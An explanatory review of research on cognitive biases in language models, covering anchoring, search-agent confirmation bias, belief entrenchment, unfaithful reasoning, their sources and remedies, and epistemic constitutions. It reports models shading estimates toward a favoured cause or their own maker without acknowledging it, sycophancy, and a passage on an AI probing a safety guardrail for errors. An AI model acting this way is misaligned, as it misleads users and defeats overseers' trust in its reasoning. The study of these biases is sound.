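A one-line instruction may have reduced anchoring slightly. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, average anchoring fell on all five anchoring stories. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the original bias. If the instruction had no effect, all five would still move in the same direction one time in 16, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

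### Bias in searching for evidence

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models equipped with a small search engine, including some of the newest in these experiments, such as Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Sol). The questions were about invented people and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The correct answer was Ines Ashdown, but some documents named Maren Morrow.

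In a test of anchoring, the first page of results always had one document for each name. Listing the document for the wrong name first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine of the ten models by between 8 and 66 percentage points, including 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for Sol. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

Part of the effect comes from models stopping before they open the correct document. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong name in 43% of the 142 trials in which it didn't open the correct document, and in none of the 58 in which it did. Sol, however, often gave the wrong name even after opening the correct document. The models could take only three actions, such as one search and two readings, so even a model that used all three might see just one document for each name. In that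 case the best response is to report the conflict, and GLM-5 declined to choose a name in 89% of trials.

Xiao and Yu also tested for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because of the effort already spent on it. They gave models a made-up record of ten searches that led nowhere. Most models were then less likely to try a better approach than they were after an equally long record of neutral searches. The drop was between 4 and 17 points for seven models and 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next. It made no detectable difference whether the record described the model's own work or another assistant's. Psychologists have linked the effect in people to feeling responsible for the failing plan, so the models' behaviour, though it looks similar, probably has a different cause.

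The last test added a wrong guess to the question, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the model to check. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for Luna and 42 for Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

Luna mostly failed because it didn't find the opposing evidence. It tended to put the suggested name into its keyword searches, which return documents that contain the keywords. The result is the same as that of human confirmation bias, but the cause may only be badly written queries. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always found the opposing evidence, but even when it opened a document containing it, it gave the wrong name about 45% of the time.

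### Predictable changes of mind

A model can also favour its existing opinion when nobody has suggested an answer. This is hard to detect in a single case, because sticking to an opinion is often right. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looks for it across many cases, using the fact that a Bayesian can't predict which way new evidence will move their beliefs on average.

The mammogram example shows why. Before the test, the probability of cancer is 1%. There is a 9.81% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability to about 9.17%, and a 90.19% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to about 0.11%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, is

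0.0981 × 9.17% + 0.9019 × 0.11% ≈ 0.9% + 0.1% = 1%

So the expected probability after the test always equals the probability before it. If a doctor expects the test to raise the probability on average, the doctor should raise it before seeing the result. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

The *Martingale Score* is the slope of the line that best predicts a reasoner's change of belief from its starting belief. Here are two imaginary reasoners who answer the same four questions:

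| Starting belief | Change, reasoner A | Change, reasoner B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −5 points | +10 points |
| 40% | −2 points | −10 points |
| 60% | +2 points | −10 points |
| 80% | +5 points | +10 points |
| **Martingale Score** | **0.17** | **0** |

The starting beliefs differ from their average, 50, by −30, −10, 10 and 30. Multiplying each difference by the change beside it and adding the results gives 340. Dividing that by the sum of the squared differences, 2,000, gives A's score of 0.17, which means that a starting belief 10 points higher goes with a change 1.7 points more positive. A's beliefs move further toward the side they started on, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. B's beliefs change more, but its starting belief doesn't predict the direction.

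He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question:

- forecasts from prediction sites, such as whether an event will happen;
- opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds;
- whether a conference accepted a research paper, given its abstract and reviews.

When the models reasoned step by step, scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and kind of question. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper reviews. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If a score of 0.1 pushed beliefs away from 50% at every step, a belief that started at 60% would reach about 66% after five.

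Two copies of the same model also debated opposite sides. Debate left no statistically significant entrenchment in forecasting, but in paper review the entrenchment score was positive in all 18 combinations and reached 0.25. Telling models to be critical of their own opinions made almost no difference overall.

A positive score can also come from underconfidence rather than stubbornness. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to events that happen 80% of the time, and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will usually push both estimates further from 50%, so the model will get a positive score for correcting its underconfident first answers. In that case, high scores should go with accurate forecasts, but He and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be worse the further a score was from zero. They found no such link in paper review, so the evidence that entrenchment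 does harm is weaker there.

The "beliefs" in the study are estimates by GPT-4o, which read each step and judged how likely the claim was at that point. They don't measure anything inside the models. GPT-4o's estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human readers. Random errors in the starting estimates can't explain the positive scores, because an estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall, which lowers the score.

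### Are the written steps the real reasoning?

Reading the steps that a reasoning model writes can reveal these biases only if the steps show what actually produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggestion that one option is correct. If the hint changes the answer but the written steps don't mention it, the steps don't fully show how the model reached that answer.

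*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this research. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently followed hints without mentioning them. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep writing steps long after settling on an answer. But two research groups reported in 2025 that the steps tend to be faithful when a model needs them to get the answer. Long arithmetic is an example, since the model has to use the intermediate results it writes down.

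Hint tests have become less useful because newer models often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to estimate unusual quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, under a different kind of pressure. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. In other trials, the causes were swapped. The threshold was always the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model would land on the "good" side half the time.

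If a fraction *q* of a model's answers favour the good cause because of the bet, and the rest favour it half the time, the total share favouring it is q + (1 − q) ÷ 2, so *q* can be calculated from the answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, *q* was about 0.8, so about 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. For GPT-5.6, *q* was 0.16. This isn't a fair ranking, because Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, and a model that gives the donation less weight has less reason to shift its estimate.

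In one trial, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows the model rejecting the bet as an attempt at manipulation and then estimating 54 million. It then revised this to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, calling both 48 and 41 million honest answers. Qwen3.6, by contrast, often wrote that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause. Summaries can be misleading, so Betley and colleagues also examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. In that reasoning, the model almost never acknowledged that the bet had affected its answer.

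This resembles the human habit of questioning unwelcome results and accepting welcome ones. Checking the steps one at a time might not reveal the bias. Nobody knows how many spots an average giraffe has, so 450, 400, 350 and 300 are all defensible guesses. The bias is in which guess the model stops at, and it becomes clear only when somebody compares many answers with the causes swapped.

The same thing happened with a more realistic question. A user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google, its own maker. Claude's written reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely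 showed whether the conflict had changed the estimate, so the user wouldn't know whether to correct for it.

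## Where do the models' biases come from, and can they be removed?

A model's written steps often don't show what biased its answer, so researchers look for the causes by training models differently and comparing the results, changing what a model reads, or examining the numbers inside it. Their experiments point to several sources of bias, including human text, reports of human behaviour and training on human approval. Such experiments have also produced ways to reduce bias, but these methods work much better on problems with a definite answer than on questions of judgment.

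### Human text

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In *instruction tuning*, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of these two stages by swapping the instruction data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They tuned each model three times on its own data and three times on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models.

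The models' scores followed their pretraining more closely than their instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. The average distance between two models' scores was about 11% smaller if they shared their pretraining, but only 4% smaller if they shared their instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

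This is good evidence that pretraining matters more than instruction data, but weaker evidence that human text causes the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists design as a separate cause. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, which can make them sensitive to the order of information regardless of the text they were trained on.

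Predicting text may itself encourage a kind of bias. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* explains this with a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Only one decoding is correct, so it shouldn't matter how common the decoded sentence is. But by Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one that maximises

P(input given output) × P(output)

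and a model's estimate of the first factor is imperfect. Suppose a model judges that the coded text fits the correct sentence 90 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 200 times more common. The model will then prefer the wrong sentence by more than two to one. Belief bias might arise in a similar way, if a model that is unsure of the logic falls back on the more familiar conclusion.

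One finding seems to conflict with the idea that biases come from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two models before and after their original instruction tuning, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive scores are in the human direction. (The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue a sure thing.)

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
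| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Most of these biases appeared only after tuning, and earlier work by Itzhak and others had found that instruction tuning often strengthens biases. But Itzhak and colleagues argue that pretraining creates hidden tendencies, which tuning brings out. In support of this, most versions of OLMo kept their negative scores in the first two rows and most versions of T5 kept their positive ones, even when tuned on the other model's instruction data. A score near zero also doesn't show that a pretrained model is unbiased, because a model that can't yet follow the question will give much the same answers with or without the feature meant to bias it.

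### Reports of what people do

A model might also pick up biases by reading about them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, they added that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people like Tenits, since 12 of either currency is worth more than 11 of the other. Yet the models themselves then favoured Tenits, about as strongly as when they were told that people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

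Another experiment concerned loss aversion. The models read about a made-up study whose participants were either loss-averse or the opposite, and then chose whether to accept similar bets. The models leaned the same way as the participants, and whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43 made no detectable difference.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then gave the models summaries of real research that described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading a summary that put the human figure at 1.96, and 1.04 times as heavily after reading one that put it at 1.07. The researchers suggest that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies.

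The experiments don't establish that this happens in training. In the last one, the models were told to answer using *only* the text supplied, so a model that copied the paper's figure was arguably following instructions. GPT-4o's figure was just 1.09 without a paper in the prompt, although its training text almost certainly included many accounts of strong loss aversion. So models can easily copy a bias described in the prompt, but descriptions of the same bias in the training text seem to have had little effect here.

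### Training on approval

After instruction tuning, many developers train models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Song and colleagues count this training as another cause of bias, because the people who compare the answers are biased too.

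The best-known result is *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, a model that maximises its expected approval will give it every time, unless something else in its training prevents this.

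OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) found that large models tended to repeat a user's views even before any training on approval, so such training isn't the only source of sycophancy.

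Such training might also hide a bias instead of removing it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe models that spoke positively about African Americans when asked directly, but assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs than people who said the same things in standard English. They argue that models learn to give the unbiased answer while the underlying association still affects their decisions. Most of their examples involve social prejudice, so it is unclear how far this applies to biases such as anchoring. They also point out that language models prefer text written by language models, which is hard to explain as a bias copied from people.

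### How a model confuses validity with plausibility

Some researchers look for biases inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, recorded these numbers just before a model judged whether a syllogism was valid. They subtracted the average activations before an "invalid" answer from the average before a "valid" answer, which gave them a *direction* for validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using questions about whether single statements were true.

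Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an imaginary model with only two shows the idea:

| About to answer | Average activation | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "valid" | (6, 2) | |
| "invalid" | (1, 2) | (6, 2) − (1, 2) = (5, 0) |
| "true" | (4, 5) | |
| "false" | (1, 1) | (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4) |

*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model is working. Suppose this model answers "valid" whenever the first number is above 3.5, and a certain argument produces the activation (2, 2). The model will call the argument invalid. If a researcher adds the plausibility direction, the activation becomes (5, 6), and the model calls the same argument valid. This happens because the two directions partly overlap. *Cosine similarity* measures the overlap, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated ones to −1 for opposite ones. Here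 it is

(5 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.6

where each 5 in the divisor is the length of one direction.

In the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined most closely, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. The validity direction overlapped little with the directions for two unrelated distinctions, one of them between harmful and harmless requests. In nine of the ten models they tested, adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in at least one layer reversed more than three quarters of validity judgments.

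Models whose two directions were more similar also tended to have a larger content effect. But that similarity can't be the whole explanation, because asking the models to reason step by step greatly reduced the content effect without detectably changing how similar the directions were.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, though they haven't tested it, that the overlap comes from the training text, where most valid arguments have true premises and therefore true conclusions. Text with few valid arguments for false conclusions gives a model little training in distinguishing validity from truth.

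To reduce the bias, they used a different direction, the average activation for all questions about validity minus the average for all questions about truth. Adding it should make the model treat the question more like one about logic. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. The content effect here is the model's accuracy when plausibility and logic agreed minus its accuracy when they conflicted, in percentage points.

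| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 81.6% | 34.8 |
| Direct answer with steering | 82.2% | 7.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no steering | 94.6% | 9.6 |

Steering removed most of the bias but hardly any of the mistakes. The model still got about 18% of the arguments wrong, though its errors now had little to do with plausibility. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias almost as much and also removed most of the errors. In another model, Qwen3-14B, steering cut the content effect from 21.3 to 4.3. The accuracy reported for Qwen3-14B with steering, 96.70%, may be a copying mistake, because it is identical to the figure for step-by-step reasoning.

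### What steering costs

Syllogisms are an easy case because each has a definite answer. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried steering on a much wider range of biases, including anchoring, sunk costs, social stereotypes and a habit of choosing the first option on a list.

Their first attempt shows how easy it is to find the wrong direction. They compared activations from prompts that could cause a bias with activations from prompts that also included a warning against it. A simple classifier could tell the two apart more than 99% of the time, but it had mostly learned to detect the warning. They then used instructions of the same form in both versions. For instance, they told the model in one version that earlier examples reliably predict future performance, and in the other that they don't. This is a better comparison, although the resulting direction may still represent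 "trust this shortcut" rather than the bias itself.

Subtracting the new directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32%. Huang and colleagues also measured the side effects on 25 general tests of ability. Llama 3.3 70B lost less than one percentage point on average. Qwen2.5 72B lost about as little when steered against stereotypes or list-order habits, but 19 points when steered against biases of judgment such as anchoring.

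More worryingly, the carefully chosen directions did only 1.6% better than random ones at reducing bias. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general, which often breaks up a habit, rather than from removing a particular bias. Warning the model in the prompt, a simpler method, greatly reduced its habit of choosing the first option but also failed on biases of judgment, making them slightly worse.

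### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

Another approach is to train the model towards a norm of reasoning. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* compares this to formal education and suggests that fully consistent reasoning would probably require changes in training, not just better prompts. In an early example, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), small models trained on text they had generated themselves, and their degrees of belief gradually became more coherent, though coherent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

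In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a teacher that also learned from evidence. The task was to recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the assistant picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant had to infer from the user's choices which of these mattered.

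The teacher was a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. It started with 624 possible sets of preferences, all equally likely, and ruled out those that didn't fit the user's choices. If a user passed over a cheap flight with one stop for an expensive direct one, for example, the program dropped every set in which price mattered much more than stops. After five rounds it recommended the right flight 81% of the time.

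Qiu and colleagues trained some models to imitate the teacher's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and others to give the answer that the user actually wanted. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds:

| Task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
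| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Wrong guesses taught the model more than correct answers, probably because nothing in the first round indicates what the user wants, so the correct answer looks random to the model. The model can learn to reproduce the Bayesian's guesses because they always follow from the evidence so far.

The model trained only on flights but also improved on hotels and web shopping. This is real transfer, particularly to shopping, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. But all three tasks involve inferring what someone wants from their choices, so the results don't show whether the training would reduce anchoring or belief bias.

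The benefit was also less clear with human users. The untrained models did well with them from the start, probably because they already predicted that people would prefer cheap flights, whereas the teacher's prior gave equal probability to preferences for cheap and expensive flights.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the teacher-trained Gemma model had learned to reason like its teacher or only to give similar answers. Its recommendations matched the teacher's 84% of the time, against 69% for the model trained on correct answers. A Bayesian should also reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. *Everything Is Prediction* notes that the order of examples in a prompt affects ordinary models' predictions, but the teacher-trained model did just as well when Tsvilodub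 and colleagues shuffled the earlier rounds.

The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the model's activations. They changed these estimates with a kind of steering, for instance by mixing in the average activation for users who strongly wanted a certain feature. The Bayesian-trained model then responded as it should 77% of the time, while the other model was close to chance at 52%.

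Finally, the researchers put the estimates read from each model into the teacher's formula for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian-trained model, this raised agreement with the teacher only from 84% to 86%. So the model was already making nearly the best use of its beliefs, and most of the remaining errors seemed to come from the beliefs.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Most reasoning models learn differently, by *reinforcement learning* on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each incorrect one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training then strengthens the correct attempts in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75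 and weakens the others in proportion to 0.25. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

This works very well for mathematics. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training had raised one model's accuracy on a competition for American school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reward depends on whether the model's answer matches a fixed one instead of on a rater's opinion, so flattery doesn't increase it.

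The evidence that these gains extend to biases is mixed. Reasoning modes helped with the puzzles that Avena and colleagues set, but didn't reliably reduce the biases that Kraishan tested. Neither study isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, since reasoning models differ from others in several ways. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect even in the older Qwen models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, which hadn't been trained to produce long chains of reasoning.

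Training models on problems with checkable answers will probably leave many biases of judgment in place. Nobody has an answer key for the number of spots on all living giraffes, or for how much a company should spend on a project. Marking answers one at a time would also miss biases that show up only when answers are compared, such as being swayed by a donation to a good cause.

Training on checkable answers can reward a bias. If 90% of the valid syllogisms in a training set have believable conclusions and 90% of the invalid ones have unbelievable conclusions, a model that ignores the logic and judges only by plausibility will earn the reward 90% of the time. Similarly, if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model with a 30% chance of being right does better by guessing than by admitting that it is unsure.

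Designers can fix some of these problems by balancing the syllogisms and rewarding forecasts with the Brier score, which favours honest probabilities. They could also give the model each question with and without an irrelevant number and reward it for answering both the same way. But a model that answered "50" to everything would be consistent, so the designers would still need a way to judge whether the answers were good.

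### A system built to explain instead of imitate

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would only explain observations and answer questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

The system would have two parts. One would produce theories that might explain the data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. In principle, each theory's weight would follow Bayes' rule, and the system's answer would average over all the theories:

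P(answer given data) = the sum of P(answer given theory) × P(theory given data), over all theories

The proposal addresses one source of bias directly. An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including its mistakes, so it might follow a favorable product review with more praise. A Scientist AI would treat the text as evidence and look for the reasons people wrote it. Suppose half of all toasters are good, and a review praises a particular toaster. Honest reviewers praise every good toaster and no bad ones, but 40% of reviewers are paid to praise whatever they are sent. The probability that this toaster is good is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. If the system learned that this reviewer had been paid, the probability would return to 50%.

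Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. Averaging the risk over theories might let dangerous actions through. If the risk is 0.1% under a theory with 90% of the weight and 30% under a theory with the other 10%, the average is only about 3%. Earlier work by Bengio and others therefore considered a more cautious rule, which uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still reasonably plausible, or 30% in this example.

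Like any learner, the system would need a prior, and Bengio and colleagues favour one that gives simpler theories more weight. Someone would still have to choose how to measure simplicity. If the correct theory isn't among those the system can consider, the guarantee behind the cautious rule no longer holds.

No computer could go through every theory, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the calculation. Bengio and colleagues argue that its answers would approach the correct probabilities with more computing power. But the flight experiments show how hard approximation can be even in a tiny world. Gemma was trained to imitate an exact Bayesian model with only 624 possibilities to consider, and its answers still differed from the model's 16% of the time. Scientists have no such model for the real world. The errors could also be largest in unusual situations, where a guardrail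 matters most. An AI trying to get a harmful action approved would have a reason to look for such errors.

Another objection is that people could easily turn the system into an agent. A user could write a program that queries the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, reports the result and repeats the process. The program would pursue that goal even though the system itself had none. This seriously weakens the hope that such a system would be safe in anyone's hands, but it is less of an objection to using the system as a source of unbiased probabilities. For that purpose, the main uncertainty is whether the network's approximation would be good enough on questions whose answers nobody can check.

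## How could good reasoning be specified for an AI?

Every method for training better reasoning needs something to train towards. Qiu and colleagues had an exact Bayesian program for Gemma to imitate, and developers who reward correct answers have an answer key. For many of the questions that people put to an AI, nobody has either, so designers must specify good reasoning some other way. Researchers have proposed four approaches:

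| Approach | What designers write down | What they leave to judgment | How somebody would notice an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written norms | Rules or principles for forming beliefs | How the principles apply to a case | The AI's behaviour conflicts with the text |
| Learning the norms from people | A method for learning from feedback | What good reasoning is, which people convey through feedback | People object to an answer or to the thinking behind it |
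| Selection by track record | Several rival sets of norms, and a test | Whether the test questions resemble the ones that matter | An AI does badly on questions with known answers |
| Understanding philosophy itself | An account of how philosophical reasoning works | Very little, if the account is complete | A step in an argument breaks the account's rules |

### Does it matter who makes an argument?

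A written norm is most useful where models don't already follow a consistent one. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Michele Loi of the University of Milan studies one such case: whether an AI should judge an argument differently depending on who makes it. Loi proposes an *epistemic constitution*, a written set of norms for how an AI should form and express beliefs.

Researchers already knew that a model's verdict on a statement can depend on who the statement is attributed to. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale found that models agreed less with statements attributed to Chinese sources. As Loi recounts, agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected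 to share their government's position, which is a reason to doubt the attribution but not to reject the statement.

Loi then ran a larger test and registered its design publicly in advance. He used six short texts, a pair with opposite positions on each of three topics: US policy on AI, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing (the "debt brake") and Swiss nuclear energy. Five chat models and one automated evaluator rated the texts under the names of different organisations, which gave 2,976 usable ratings. Each came from a separate request, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones. These are GPT-6 Sol's average ratings for the two American texts:

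| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From national security | 0.359 | 0.639 | +0.28 |
| From civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | −0.02 |

The effect of the name on GPT-6 Sol must depend on the content of the argument, because the gap between the two names was 0.28 on one text and almost zero on the other. A general preference for College Republicans would have helped both arguments equally, and a weaker national-security text would have lost the same amount under both names, so even together these explanations can't account for the difference.

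The model most likely rated the argument lower because an anti-war group wouldn't usually argue from national security. Loi considers this explanation supported but not proven. The test had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or the Republicans' name raised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also treated two German organisations differently although Loi had placed both on the same side of the debt-brake debate, so a simple penalty for switching sides can't explain all the results. GPT-4o and the automated evaluator showed only small effects on every pair he tested.

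Another experiment seems to show the opposite. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labeled as written by a human and 2.53 when they were labeled as written by an AI. The labels hardly changed the ratings given by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

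Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast, but the labels probably can. "Human" and "AI" don't imply a position on snakes or passwords, so no comment on those topics could clash with them, whereas a comment on war can clash with CODEPINK's well-known views. A model that passes a test with neutral labels may still fail one with political names.

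Labels that refer to the model itself have small effects too. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another assistant. But they corrected every wrong answer under either label, so an audit of corrections alone would have missed the difference. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models committed more readily to a view on a moral dilemma if the prompt called it "your" earlier judgment, though this effect was much weaker in five newer models.

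### Why ignoring the source isn't neutral

Telling a model to ignore who is speaking is right for a mathematical proof, since anyone can check the steps. But an AI usually can't check what users and documents tell it, and Loi argues that the source is then part of the evidence.

Suppose an AI thinks it 50% likely that a proposed carbon tax would leave industry unharmed. An environmental group would say that the tax is harmless 90% of the time if it is, and 80% of the time if it isn't. An industry association would rarely say so: 30% of the time if it is true and 3% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the same sentence should have very different effects:

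- from the environmental group: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%
- from the industry association: 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.03) ≈ 91%

An AI that ignored the source would throw away most of this evidence. The industry association's statement is what Loi calls a costly signal, because the speaker gives something up by making it. The inference can fail if someone forged the statement, or if the association gains from the tax in a way outsiders can't see.

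The calculation also concerns only whether the claim is true, not whether the association's argument is well constructed. Loi therefore wants an AI to judge three things separately: how good the argument's reasoning and evidence are, how credible the source is on the topic, and whether the source really said it. In the written evaluations he examined, doubts about whether the source would say such a thing seemed to lower the argument's score.

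An earlier, exploratory audit suggests that models have no settled rule for judging arguments that don't fit the speaker's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the position didn't fit her party. It raised its rating of an argument for *reforming* the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind made the case more credible. Loi presented the names one after another in a single conversation, so their order may also have mattered.

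### A "Platonic" or a "Liberal" constitution?

Loi distinguishes two kinds of epistemic constitution. In a *Platonic* one, the designers decide in advance what correct reasoning is, and the default is to ignore sources. In a *Liberal* one (he means the word in a constitutional sense, not a party-political one), they set fair procedures for inquiry and leave the conclusions open. A norm passes his test if nobody who wants a cooperative, self-correcting search for truth could reasonably reject it. He derives eight principles:

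- Make reasons and judgments about sources open to inspection.
- Give extra weight to testimony that really cost the speaker something.
- Answer a challenge with reasons.
- Change your mind because of reasons, not social pressure.
- Be as confident as the evidence warrants.
- Show whether a claim comes from training, inference, the conversation or a search.
- Describe disagreements fairly.
- Give the same verdict when only the wording changes.

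The Platonic approach is much easier to audit. A tester can swap the name on an argument and count any change in the AI's rating as an error. Its rules could also take the source into account, for example by crediting relevant experts or people who speak against their own interests. Loi replies that what people stand to lose by speaking out varies by person and institution, so the list of rules would never end. He thinks people handle such cases with unstated rules that depend on context, and that nobody knows how to write them all down.

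The Liberal approach makes better use of evidence, but violations are harder to detect. Loi accepts that two systems could follow all eight principles and reach different conclusions. In his view, a rating that changes when the name changes gives auditors a case to examine but doesn't by itself show a violation. The principles can even permit confirmation bias in a debate where each side attacks the other's weak arguments.

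Much of this disagreement disappears if the AI divides the task, as Loi himself recommends for mixed cases. It can ignore the speaker's name when it rates an argument's logic and use it when it estimates whether the premises are true. Auditors could then apply the strict test to the logic rating. The division isn't always clean, since an overall "strength" rating may cover premises that rest on the speaker's word.

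### What the developers have written

AI companies already publish documents that include some norms of reasoning. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* treats honesty as part of being ethical, and honesty includes being calibrated, which means Claude's confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even if this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Anthropic also wants Claude to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones.

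OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. One group of its principles is headed "Seek the truth together". According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules in the 2025 version include not lying, not being sycophantic, assuming an objective point of view and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, which should discourage the guessing that a simple answer key rewards.

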